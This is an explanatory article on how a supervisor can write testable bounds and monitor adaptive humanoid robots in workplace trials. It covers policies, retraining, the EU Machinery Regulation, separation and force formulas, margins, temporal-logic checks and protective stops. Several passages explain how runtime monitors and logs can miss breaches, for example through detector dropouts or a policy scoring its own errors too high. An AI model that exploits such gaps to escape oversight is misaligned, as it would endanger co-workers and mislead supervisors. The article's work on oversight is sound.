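# Judging whether an adaptive humanlike robot stays within agreed bounds in workplace trials

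## Adaptive humanlike robots at work and what a field trial is

A humanlike robot, or humanoid, has a torso and two arms, moves on legs or a wheeled base, and is meant for spaces built for people. Factories have used robot arms for decades, and a dedicated welding installation is still cheaper and more reliable than several humanoid welders, according to *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) in the Russian business daily Vedomosti. The case for the human shape is that the aisles, shelves and tools already exist, so the owner does not have to rebuild the workplace. The same robot can also switch to a different job when somebody loads new software. This makes it awkward to supervise, because new software can also change how the robot does its old job.

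A field trial is a time-limited run of such a robot in a real workplace, on real tasks, with agreed rules for stopping it. Min's *Can AI robots work alongside humans?* describes one at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. HMND 01, a robot from the British company Humanoid, picked up, moved and set down containers that the factory's workers use, and ran autonomously for more than eight hours. Before such a trial, the parties agree on bounds, which are limits on the robot's conduct written so that a breach can be recognised, such as how near it may come to a person while moving or how fast it may travel in an aisle.

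Companies use "trial", "pilot" and "deployment" loosely, but Volvo Cars is more careful than most. It has put AEON robots, wheeled humanoids from Hexagon Robotics, on the floor of its plant in Ghent, Belgium. Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers* describes the current work as training and validation. A pilot with more robots is due in the first half of 2027, and production use is due in the middle of that year.

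### A policy in place of a program

A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that a programmer specified. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes the shift since then: engineers used to drive advanced robots by remote control or program them painstakingly by hand, and now they can give them goals. What connects the goal to the movement is the policy, the learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. In symbols,

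$$a = \pi_\theta(h, g)$$

where $h$ is what the robot has sensed up to this moment (camera images, joint positions, perhaps the last few seconds of both), $g$ is the instruction, $a$ is the next movement, and $\theta$ is a very long list of numbers that training has set. The robot repeats this calculation many times a second.

Developers set $\theta$ through training rather than by hand. One common method is imitation learning, in which people demonstrate a task and a training procedure adjusts $\theta$ until the policy's movements match theirs. *In-Context VLA* (2026) gives a small example in which people guided a humanoid called the AgiBot G1 through desktop tasks by teleoperation, or control from a distance, and the recordings were used as training data. Each task then began with a plain sentence that named the arm to use, the object to pick up and the compartment to put it in. For balance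 and walking, developers rely more on simulation. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* describes how Agility Robotics, the Oregon company behind the legged robot Digit, used simulation software to develop the robot's whole-body control.

$\theta$ contains no line such as "keep one metre from people", so an engineer judging the robot cannot look up that rule and check it. Makers therefore add a runtime monitor, separate software or hardware that watches the robot and stops or overrides it when a limit is near. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes a dedicated industrial computer that the company put on board Digit to step in if the main control system had a bug or made a bad decision.

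The robot's safety hardware is not fully separate from its learned software. In Digit 5, the newest model, an independent safety controller triggers the robot's response when a person is too close, but AI algorithms detect people, according to Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. If a later version of the detector took longer to detect someone crouching behind a pallet, the robot would stop later even though the controller had not changed.

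### How the robot can change

Adaptation here means any change in how the robot responds to the same situation. It can happen during a task, through retraining on site data, or through a fleet-wide update.

Adjustment within a task does not change $\theta$. Suppose a carton slips out of the robot's grippers and the robot grips it lower down on the next attempt. The slip is now part of $h$, so the same policy produces a different movement. The policy's input has changed, but a person standing nearby sees the same carton and a new movement, and that person's view is the one that counts in a trial. Once the slip drops out of $h$, the adjustment disappears too.

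Retraining on site data makes a lasting change to $\theta$. For example, a warehouse might switch to a glossier packing tape, and the robot might keep fumbling the cartons sealed with it. Staff spend an afternoon guiding the robot through good grasps, and an engineer retrains the policy on the recordings. The following week, the robot handles the new cartons well, but it also handles the old ones slightly differently than before.

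Adapting a robot to a job can take considerable effort. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot at a Siemens factory in Erlangen that had to pick a transparent bag of accessories from a cluttered pile, insert it into the space left in a cardboard package, and make sure that nothing stuck up above the level where the package closes. The team started with a pretrained policy. They collected demonstrations, sorted them, retrained the policy and evaluated it, then repeated the cycle with more examples aimed at recovering from failures. They gathered 2,535 episodes, about ten hours of data, for this one job.

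City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes a similar case, with 15 Kuavo humanoids in a Chinese wheel-bearing workshop. When they arrived, the robots could not hold the parts steadily, and they went through about 15,000 grasping iterations in training. Oil on the floor, shifting light and the movement of staff then forced the engineers to keep refining the data. The movement of staff matters to a supervisor because where people walk can shape the policy that later controls the robots around them.

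A fleet update comes from the maker and reaches every robot at once. A robot in Ohio might take corners more tightly on Monday because the maker retrained the policy on recordings from a warehouse in Georgia. Nobody in Ohio made the change, and the problem that prompted it may never have occurred there. Agility Robotics plans to train Digit 5 in further manipulation skills, which would presumably arrive as updates.

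### Who takes part, and what each can see

The maker builds the robot, trains the policy and can replace it. How much the maker knows about what happens on the floor depends on what the robot transmits. According to Agility Robotics, its robot Digit processes sensor data on board and sends system health and diagnostic information to Arc, the company's cloud platform for running fleets. The maker may therefore know that a joint overheated but not who was standing beside the robot.

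The site operator is the company whose workplace is used for the trial. It sets the layout, tasks and shifts, and decides who may enter the robot's area. Arc also supports mapping the building and defining the robot's workflows, and displays uptime, throughput and the mean time between incidents, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). These figures measure production. A robot that passed ten centimetres from somebody's head all day without stopping would still do well on uptime and throughput. It would also do well on incidents unless somebody had decided beforehand to count such a pass as an incident.

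The robot's maker and the site operator both have a financial stake in the trial's result. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports, from an Agility filing with the US securities regulator, that employers pay about $500,000 to test Digit in their own operations. This is a good reason to make one person, the supervisor, responsible for judging the robot's conduct and for pausing or ending the trial. The supervisor can watch the floor, talk to the people who work there and halt the robot. But the maker and the site operator hold the logs and notices of software changes, and the supervisor gets them only if the trial agreement provides for it.

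Co-workers see the robot more closely and for longer than anyone else, but they generally cannot see which version of the policy is running. Digit 5 gives them light and sound cues before it moves. Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos* (2026) reports that it has a stop button and a safety display on its back, and that it can sit down with its motors off so that workers can approach more safely. To press the button, a worker must already be within arm's reach of the 129-kilogram machine. A pendant, a portable control carried by a member of staff, works from further away, and Agility Robotics had already given customers' staff one for earlier models. An intervention is any act by which a person pauses, resets, corrects or takes over the robot.

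Remote operators see through the robot's cameras and control it from a distance. Depending on the system, they may free it when it is stuck or drive it through a whole task. Some remote roles are more limited. Rocking Robots reported in 2025 that Arc had gained remote diagnostics and maintenance, which need not involve moving the robot. To people on the floor, a careful detour around a colleague looks the same whether the robot's policy or a remote operator produced it. A supervisor who has no record of when remote operators were active will sometimes mistake an operator's caution for the robot's.

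### Where things stood in late 2026

Robot makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm IDC. Sellers reports that about 30% went into real-world work and the rest went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* puts production in China alone at more than 40,000 for the same six months. Production figures can include robots that have not yet shipped, and the two counts may also define "humanoid" differently, so each number is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

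Most of the robots now at work do narrow jobs. Each deployment that Sellers reviews covers a single task in a single controlled area, and Vedomosti describes most factory projects as tests. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, the Figure 03 robot arrived in June 2026 to take mixed parts out of large containers and lay them on trolleys in the right order. BMW is also trying Hexagon's AEON robot in Leipzig. It had begun production tasks there by June, and Hexagon was aiming for regular use by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *Volvo’s Humanoid Robots Get Their First Factory Assignment Ahead of 2027 Pilot*.

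Legged robots have mostly worked behind barriers. Agility Robotics states that every humanoid it has deployed in the field operates inside a workcell, an area physically closed off from employees. This is safe but hard to scale. Daniel Diez, then the company's chief business officer, said that a warehouse could not hold 150 robots if each needed its own plexiglass walls (quoted in Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). According to the same article, legged humanoids are less predictable near people than wheeled ones and pose a bigger risk.

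Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot meant to work outside a workcell, on 15 September 2026. It stands 1.81 metres tall and repeatedly lifts loads of up to 22.7 kilograms. When it detects a person, it steers around them, stops or sits down. Claims Journal counts nine customer facilities, and the company pointed to more than 65,000 hours of operation. Those hours equal about seven and a half years of one robot running day and night, a long record for this industry, but Digit 4 logged them behind barriers. They are decent evidence that Agility can keep a legged robot moving plastic bins. They include very little exposure to people walking down the same aisle, which is the situation Digit 5 is meant for. Exposure here means time or encounters in which a given kind of breach could have happened.

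Since September the news has been more about preparation than use. In October Agility announced a partnership with FORT Robotics, a safety-equipment company. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager halt a robot immediately, and systems that give the robot information from beyond its own sensors. Agility's shares began trading in November. On 4 December the German investor report *Agility Robotics Aktie* still put delivery to the first customers in the first half of 2027.

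Coverage up to that date reports no certificate for Digit 5. An earlier Digit passed an independent field evaluation on a customer's production line, but Agility Robotics says only that it expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, which the robot needs for sale in the European Union. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that ISO 25785-1, the international safety standard for robots that must balance to stay upright, was still in committee in September. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that the standard's developers are aiming to publish it around May 2028. If the schedules for the standard and Digit 5 both hold, the robot will work among people for about a year before the standard is published.

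Other makers do hold certificates. China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026) reports that the German testing organisation TÜV Rheinland awarded the AGIBOT A3 Ultra humanoid certificates for electrical, mechanical and functional safety in September. A product certificate cannot establish how the robot will behave in a particular warehouse after two rounds of retraining. TÜV SÜD, another German testing body, acknowledges that there are still only a limited number of established procedures for turning tests of AI-based systems into evidence fit for certification.

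### Sharing a space, taking turns, holding the same part

"Working alongside people" covers arrangements that expose people in quite different ways.

When a person and a robot share a space, they do separate jobs but their paths cross. An interview about Agility in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* gives the example of a person meeting a humanoid in an aisle. The robot has to tell the person from a stone pillar and then make itself harmless. The danger is a collision or a fall, and exposure grows the more often people and robots pass each other.

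Working in sequence means that the robot and the worker take turns at one place. TecnoAndroid gives the example that Digit 5 could stack goods on a pallet and pause while a worker swaps the full pallet for an empty one. The robot may be still when the worker arrives. The danger is that it restarts while a hand is still under the load, so the number to count is handovers.

When a robot and a person work on the same object, such as a long panel they carry together, a bound on separation has no meaning because force passes from the robot to the person through the object for as long as both hold it. Even a stop can hurt someone if the robot lets go or freezes while the person is still walking.

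Agility Robotics says Digit 5 offers "cooperative safety", which it defines as operating in the same space as people, at a safe distance, without barriers. The term sounds like the closest of these arrangements, but none of the jobs the company lists for the robot, which include unloading pallets, tending machines and inspecting goods, involves a person and the robot holding the same object. If a site buys a robot to work in shared aisles and later has it steady a part for a fitter, it has started a different trial, regardless of the wording of the contract.

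In any of these arrangements, the supervisor has to answer three questions. Is the robot within its bounds now? Will it stay within them, given that its policy may be different next month? When its behavior changes, is the cause the policy, the site, the people around it, or a remote operator?

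## Writing the bounds so that a breach can be recognised

Everyone at a site can agree that a robot should "behave safely", but that wording is too vague for anyone to show later that it didn't. Suppose a humanoid turns while carrying a bin, and the bin passes half a metre from the head of a picker stooping at the next shelf. If the picker says that the robot came far too close and the maker's engineer replies that nothing touched her, both can cite the same sentence in the trial agreement.

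A testable bound states beforehand what somebody will measure, the limit, when the limit applies, and which instrument's reading counts. One example is "While a person is within 3 metres, no part of the robot or its load moves faster than 0.25 metres per second, according to the ceiling cameras." The limit may turn out to be a poor one, but after the robot has carried a bin past someone, the supervisor can look up the speed and say whether the robot broke the bound.

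### Five kinds of bound

Most of what a site means by "safe" concerns where the robot goes, how it moves near people, which tasks it does, whose instructions it follows and what it changes about itself. The numbers in the table are made up for an imaginary warehouse, and a real site would have to work out its own.

| Kind of bound | Vague wording | Testable wording | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
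| Place | The robot stays in its area. | No part of the robot or its load crosses the yellow line beside aisle 4. | A laser scanner along the line, separate from the robot's own navigation |
| Motion and force near people | The robot is careful around people. | While anyone is within 3 m, no part of the robot or its load moves faster than 0.25 m/s. | Ceiling cameras for distance and speed, with the robot's joint sensors as a cross-check |
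| Permitted tasks | The robot does only warehouse work. | The robot moves grey bins of up to 15 kg from conveyor 2 to the trolleys and handles nothing else. | Video checked against the task log, and load readings from the wrists |
| Whose instructions count | The robot obeys authorised staff. | The robot starts or changes a task only on a command from the shift lead's tablet. Anyone may stop it. | A command log with the sender's identity, in which some task start has no matching command |
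| What the robot may change about itself | The robot doesn't learn anything dangerous. | From the start of a shift to its end, the policy, the person detector and the stored skills match the version that the supervisor accepted. | A digital fingerprint of each file, taken at both ends of the shift |

A bound on where a robot may go has to define which parts of the robot it covers. A humanoid standing well inside the line can reach over it, and a legged one such as Digit 5 could topple across it. Whether a breach is detected also depends on the instrument used to measure position. A robot estimates its position from its own map, and if the estimate is 40 centimetres out, the robot can step over the line while its log shows it inside. A scanner on the floor would detect the breach.

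For tasks, a list of permitted tasks works better than a list of forbidden ones. Suppose a bin slides under the conveyor, and the robot kneels and reaches for it, close to the hands of a fitter working there. Nobody had thought to forbid this, but it is plainly a breach if the robot may do only the tasks listed. The supervisor can add fetching bins to the list later if it turns out to be harmless.

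Some robots take instructions as plain sentences, as the AgiBot G1 did in its desktop tasks. If such a robot also has a microphone, a driver who calls out "leave that one" to a colleague may redirect it by accident. The bound on instructions should therefore allow only a few people to start the robot but everyone to stop it. Instructions should not override the limits on place and motion. A shift lead may tell the robot to start another trolley, but telling it to hurry does not lift the speed limit.

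The bound on self-change is the least familiar. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that go on improving after delivery. It divides what such a robot can alter into five parts: its policy, its perception, its memory (including stored skills), its workflow (how it breaks a job into steps) and its body, meaning the calibration and sensor settings that its software relies on. The survey finds that recent methods increasingly add small, reversible modules and leave the main model unchanged. A bound that froze only the policy's numbers $\theta$ would miss those additions, so the fingerprint has to cover every file that can affect movement. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, and it changes if they do.

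Nguyen and colleagues also find that current safeguards largely fail to cover changes to the robot's body. If a robot recalibrates its wrist after a knock, the same policy may put the hand three centimetres from where it used to go. Robots still need recalibration because joints wear and sensors drift. The site could allow the robot to make small corrections up to a stated size, and require it to stop and call a technician if it needs a larger one.

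Another reason "No learning during the shift" would be too strict is that, read literally, it would forbid the robot from gripping a slipped carton lower down on the next attempt. That adjustment doesn't change the files, so the fingerprint stays the same, but the limits on motion still apply. The supervisor decides whether to accept a new version through a separate procedure, but the fingerprint check needs an accepted version to compare against.

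### What the Machinery Regulation requires

Parts of these bounds are about to become law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027, under Article 54 of the consolidated text of 29 May 2026. Robots that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the directive before that date can stay on sale, so in early 2027 two robots of the same model in neighbouring plants may be subject to different legislation.

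Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, which sets out the design requirements for machines, covers control systems. Part of it applies only to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are meant to operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space". Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. It must also be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.

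Another rule in the same section covers every machine. It bars changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, whether the machine or its operators generate them, and expressly includes changes made during the machine's learning phase. A maker has to comply even if it argues that its robot is not self-evolving.

The phrase "task and movement space" fits the bounds on place and tasks well, but it doesn't specify how large the space is. Annex III requires the manufacturer to determine the machine's limits as part of its risk assessment. A manufacturer that wants to sell to many customers has good reason to set wide limits, which might cover a whole warehouse floor. A site that wants the robot kept to one aisle must therefore write that limit into the trial agreement. If the robot then leaves the aisle, this breaches the agreement but may not breach the law.

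The rule on the learning phase is hard to use as a bound because it depends on whether a change "could" be hazardous, and logs don't record this. For example, after staff retrain a robot to handle glossier tape, its elbow may swing wider, and whether this endangers anyone depends on who stands next to it. The trial agreement could more simply forbid every change that the supervisor has not accepted, and leave the question of danger to the tests before acceptance.

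The duty to keep records will also be of limited help to a supervisor. The European Union requires the data on safety decisions "exclusively" so that the maker can demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and the supervisor gets no right to see them. The data also concern the safety system, so they might not explain why the robot took an odd route to the trolleys. Section 1.1.9 is more useful. It requires the robot to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, provide that information at any time in an easily accessible form, and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. A maker might argue that only the safety controller's software is necessary for safe operation, so the trial agreement should also name the policy and the person detector.

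Section 1.2.2 already has a rule that can be used for the bound on instructions. If a machine has several control positions, using one must block the use of the others, except for stop controls. Likely control positions for the robot are a shift lead's tablet and a remote operator's console. If both can move the robot at once, the log may not show whose instruction it was following.

Where relevant, Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, "such as what it is going to do and why". The Regulation defines operators as the people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine, so the duty to communicate does not extend to a picker crossing the aisle. A site can protect the picker with a bound of its own, for example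 that a lamp visible from 5 metres lights up at least two seconds before the robot takes its first step. Time stamps for the lamp and the legs would show a breach. The "why" is harder to test, because a robot can display a reason that played no part in producing the movement.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Regulation through the Digital Omnibus, a wider law on AI. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the January date or the wording of section 1.2.1. The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP points out in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing safety requirements remain fully applicable until the additions arrive.

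### Does a model that no longer changes count as "self-evolving"?

The Regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour". Annex I lists safety components, and safety systems built into machines, that have such behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function. According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party must assess these. Most learned models in machinery stop changing before delivery. If they still count as self-evolving, a third party has to assess almost every person detector that uses machine learning.

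A person detector can almost certainly have a safety function. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) give the example of a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop or a reduction in speed. The guidelines interpret the AI Act, which has its own definitions, but the example also fits the Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety function. People instead dispute whether the detector evolves.

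The testing company Intertek (2025) reads the phrase broadly. It argues that the Regulation applies to what a system can do, regardless of when the learning took place. A network with fixed parameters still responds to patterns that were not in its training data, and nobody programmed those responses, so on this view the rule covers even that network. Intertek would gain from the broad reading because it sells assessments of this kind, though that does not make its argument wrong.

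In the trade press, Payne's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* (2026) gives a narrower reading. It contrasts static navigation algorithms with, for example, an algorithm that continuously updates its collision-avoidance parameters from sensor data. Engineering usage is consistent with this reading. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) describes a trained model that does not keep learning in use as "static" and deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. Nguyen and colleagues count an update as self-evolution only if it comes from the robot's own experience, has a lasting effect and is autonomous, and a frozen policy meets none of these conditions.

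The wording of the law seems to favour the narrow reading. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties, and the law would hardly need to mention both if every learned model were self-evolving. In the recitals, the European Union refers to machines that "can learn to perform new actions" and to risks that arise during a product's lifecycle from an intended evolution of its behaviour. A model that stopped changing at the factory would not evolve in this way.

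The purpose of the law gives the broad reading more support. One ground for putting a category of machinery on the strictest list is that existing risk assessment methods are uncertain for a new technology, and that is also true of frozen networks. Determinism is less reassuring than it sounds, because a humanoid's input consists of camera images and recent joint positions. A moved pallet or a different shadow changes that input, so the same input may never recur.

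Neither reading is a good fit for fleet updates, in which the maker replaces a model that never changes by itself. Under the recitals, though, the maker's risk assessment should cover software updates that the maker foresaw at the time of sale.

Official guidance has not resolved the dispute. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that four European manufacturers' associations told the Commission the meaning was unclear and asked it to delay the AI provisions by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation objected in November 2025, arguing that outside assessment is crucial for these machines. By March 2026 the associations had dropped the AI delay from their request without giving a reason. In April the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions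 in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*. The guide's first chapters, endorsed on 5 November, cover section 1.1.9 and parts of 1.2.1. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the draft on AI safety functions still lacked full approval as of October. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

A supervisor can write the bounds before learning what the maker means by "self-evolving", since a fingerprint either changes or stays the same under any reading of the term. Asking the maker which reading it followed is still worthwhile, because that reading may determine whether anyone outside the company has examined the person detector.

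### Speed, distance and force near people

The law doesn't specify distances or forces. Engineers usually take those from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. A major revision of ISO 10218 in 2025 absorbed much of ISO/TS 15066. Both documents were written for robot arms that stay put when their motors stop, which a legged humanoid may not do. The draft ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap.

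One of their methods, speed and separation monitoring, keeps the robot far enough away to stop before a person can reach it. In simplified form, the required distance is

$$S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z$$

Here $v_h$ is the speed at which the person approaches, which the specification sets at 1.6 metres per second unless the site monitors it. $T_r$ is the time between the person appearing and the robot starting to brake, and $T_s$ is the time braking takes. $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person, and $B$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ allows for an arm that reaches past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z$ allows for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

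A robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.3 seconds and then brakes evenly to a halt in 0.6 seconds takes 0.9 seconds to stop. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second could cover 1.44 metres. The robot covers 0.3 metres before it starts braking and another 0.3 while braking. With 0.16 metres for reach and 0.10 for measurement error, the required distance is 2.3 metres. More than half of it comes from the person's walking, so a slow reaction adds substantially to the distance even when the robot is hardly moving. The result is also only as accurate as the stopping time, which somebody has to measure on the actual robot with its actual load.

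The other method, power and force limiting, accepts that the robot may touch someone and limits how hard. For sustained pressing, ISO/TS 15066 gives 140 newtons for the hand, 140 for the chest and 65 for the face. For a brief knock it allows twice as much on the hand and the chest, but gives no such allowance for the face. There are separate limits on pressure, since a corner hurts more than a flat panel at the same force. To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring:

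$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_h} + \frac{1}{m_r}\right)^{-1}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the permitted force, $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, and $m_h$ and $m_r$ are the effective masses of the body part and of the moving part of the robot. For the chest, the specification uses 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kilograms. If an arm with an effective mass of 10 kilograms bumps someone's chest, the limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of about 0.63 metres per second. If all 129 kilograms of Digit 5 walked into the same person as one rigid mass, the speed limit would be about 0.32 metres per second, much slower than a stroll. The estimate also assumes that the person can move backwards. Someone standing against a shelf could get trapped, and then the lower force limit for sustained pressing applies.

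A site that wants a humanoid to walk at a useful speed will therefore rely mostly on keeping distance between the robot and people, and reserve force limits for slow arm work. Neither method covers the robot falling on someone.

### The margin

The required distance makes it possible to measure how close the robot came to a breach, as well as whether it committed one. This is the margin:

$$m = \min_{t}\,\bigl(d(t) - S(t)\bigr)$$

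where $d(t)$ is the actual distance between robot and person at time $t$ and $S(t)$ is the distance required at that moment. A negative margin means that the robot breached the bound.

Suppose the requirement stays at 2.3 metres and four successive readings are 2.6, 2.4, 2.2 and 2.5 metres. The differences are 0.3, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 metres. The margin is the smallest of these, −0.1 metres, so the robot was in breach at the third reading. The average distance is 2.425 metres, which is above the requirement, so a weekly report of average distances would not show the breach.

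In practice, the required distance usually changes with the robot's speed. If the same robot had slowed to 0.5 metres per second by the third reading and could brake just as sharply, it would have needed only about 1.45 metres, so 2.2 metres would have been more than enough. The log therefore has to record speed and distance with the same time stamps, because distances alone would make a robot that slows down near people look worse than it is.

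Readings can also miss the moment when the person and robot are closest. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a robot moving at 1 metre per second can close a gap at 2.6 metres per second. If the readings of 2.4 and 2.2 metres were a second apart, the two could have come as close as one metre between them. With ten readings a second, the distance can fall at most 13 centimetres below the lower of two neighbouring readings. The agreement should state the sampling rate and, if the possible fall is large, require it to be subtracted from the lower reading.

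The parties also need to decide beforehand how to handle sensor error. The requirement of 2.3 metres already includes 10 centimetres for measurement error, so excusing a 10-centimetre breach as within the cameras' error would allow for that error twice and loosen the bound.

Margins are also useful on days without a breach. A shift whose smallest margin was 5 centimetres came much closer to a breach than one whose smallest was 90. A site can choose a threshold, say 20 centimetres, and log a near miss when the robot stays within the bound by less than that. Each bound should have its own margin, in its own units, because a combined safety score would let a large distance from the yellow line make up for excessive speed beside a person.

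### Writing a bound in temporal logic

Many bounds apply only under some condition. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time, makes the condition explicit. "Whenever a person is near, speed stays below $v$" becomes

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(d(t) < D \;\rightarrow\; v_r(t) < v\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". With $D$ at 3 metres and $v$ at 0.25 metres per second, the formula is the bound on motion from the table. A program can check it against a year of logs without anyone interpreting the word "careful".

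The margin for this bound is the smallest value of $v - v_r(t)$ over the moments when someone is near. For example, three readings might show the robot moving at 0.90, 0.22 and 0.31 metres per second while the person is 3.4, 2.8 and 2.5 metres away. The first reading doesn't count, because nobody is within 3 metres. The other two give 0.03 and −0.06, so the robot breached the bound by 0.06 metres per second.

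One weakness of the bound is easier to see in the formula than in the English sentence. If nobody comes within 3 metres of the robot all day, the formula is true however fast the robot moves. A result of no breaches then means very little, so the log should include how often someone came within 3 metres as well as the result.

The formula also demands the impossible. When someone steps round a corner 2 metres away, a robot that was moving at 1 metre per second is in breach before it could possibly have slowed down. The site can allow for this by applying the limit only once the person has been near for some time $\tau$:

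$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathbf{H}_{[0,\tau]}(d < D) \;\rightarrow\; v_r < v\bigr)$$

$\mathbf{H}_{[0,\tau]}$ means "throughout the last $\tau$ seconds". For the robot in the example, $\tau$ would be 0.9 seconds, its reaction time plus its braking time. But this version can miss a breach, because the 0.9 seconds start again whenever the sensor fails to detect the person, even for a single frame. If the detector dropped out every half second, the robot could keep up full speed indefinitely without a recorded breach. The distance has to come from an instrument that keeps track of people through short gaps in detection, preferably not the robot's own detector.

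The same notation works for instructions. "Every task start follows a command from the tablet within the previous ten seconds" is a condition on two logs, and a program can list the starts that fail it. The program cannot find unlogged commands, so a bound on instructions requires that every way of commanding the robot be logged.

### Bounds that resist measurement

Some of the things people most want from a robot, such as not being startled by it, are hard to express this way. Section 1.3.7 of the Regulation requires makers to adapt their preventive measures to the psychological stress that working around a machine can cause, both where people only share a space with the machine and where they interact with it. It sets no numerical limit for this stress, and it is hard to see what that limit could be.

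A site can write a bound on the conduct that usually startles people, such as "The robot does not come within 2 metres of anyone from behind unless it sounded its tone at least two seconds earlier." Cameras can show which way the person was facing, and the robot's log can show when the tone sounded. This bound is useful, but it is not the same as the original. A new employee may jump at the tone itself, and an experienced one who saw the robot reflected in a window may not mind a breach.

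It therefore makes sense to keep the bound on approaches and to count reports of being startled separately, for instance with a button that anyone can press or a question at the end of the shift. If these reports increase while the robot keeps to the bound, the bound needs rewriting. The site should avoid making the reports themselves a bound, because people who know that pressing the button may end the trial will press it more or less often than they otherwise would, depending on what they think of the robot.

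A breach of "ask when unsure" is harder to recognise, because the condition refers to something inside the robot. Some policies produce a confidence score, and the bound could require the robot to call for help whenever the score drops below a limit. But if the policy scores its mistakes above that limit, the robot can make them without calling for help or breaching the bound. Retraining can also shift the scores, so that 0.8 no longer indicates the same reliability as before.

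A better approach is to list situations in which any sensible person would ask for help. The robot must stop and call if it cannot read a label, if two bins fit the instruction, or if a bin weighs over 10% more than its listed weight. Staff can set up such cases, say 20 over a week at times the maker doesn't know, and count how often the robot calls, recording a breach whenever it guesses instead. A robot that called before every bin would pass this test, so the site also needs a limit on calls in ordinary cases. Otherwise staff will get used to approving whatever the robot asks.

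Listing the situations in which a robot must ask turns part of "ask when unsure" into a bound that the robot can visibly break. The list leaves out situations that nobody anticipated, where a question from the robot would be most useful.

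## Testing the stop before people come near

Most bounds on a robot's motion rely on the robot being able to stop. A protective stop is an automatic halt triggered when a person or object enters a guarded area. If the robot walks too fast beside a picker or reaches over the yellow line, this stop is supposed to end the movement before anyone gets hurt. But stopping is itself a difficult movement for a legged robot, and it can fail.

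### Why cutting the power makes a walking robot fall

An ordinary machine is safe without power. If someone opens the gate to a welding arm, a switch disconnects the motors, the brakes close, and the arm stays still indefinitely. Engineers call such a machine fail-passive because it needs neither power nor working software to remain safe.

A walking robot collapses if it loses power. Its safe state is to stand still in balance, which it can do only as long as the balance policy, the sensors and the motors keep working. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Agility Robotics had this problem with its Digit robot. The third generation had only a remote emergency stop, so the company added a safety controller outside the robot. If the robot lost contact with that controller, it fell, which the company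 acknowledges created new risks. Agility later moved the controller on board and changed how the robot stops.

EN 60204-1, the European standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop keeps the motors powered while the machine brakes, then cuts the power once it is at rest. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. Digit now has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can halt without falling over, according to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

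A biped that stops upright doesn't fit category 1 well, because it still needs power after it has stopped. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare their robot's halt to category 1, but they have not verified whether or when the power goes off. If the power stays on, the halt is closer to category 2, which EN 60204-1 doesn't accept for an emergency stop. One solution is for the robot to sit down before its power is cut, as Digit 5 can, since a seated robot stays where it is without power. But sitting down takes time and moves the robot's knees and hips, so a site that relies on it has to test it as part of the stop.

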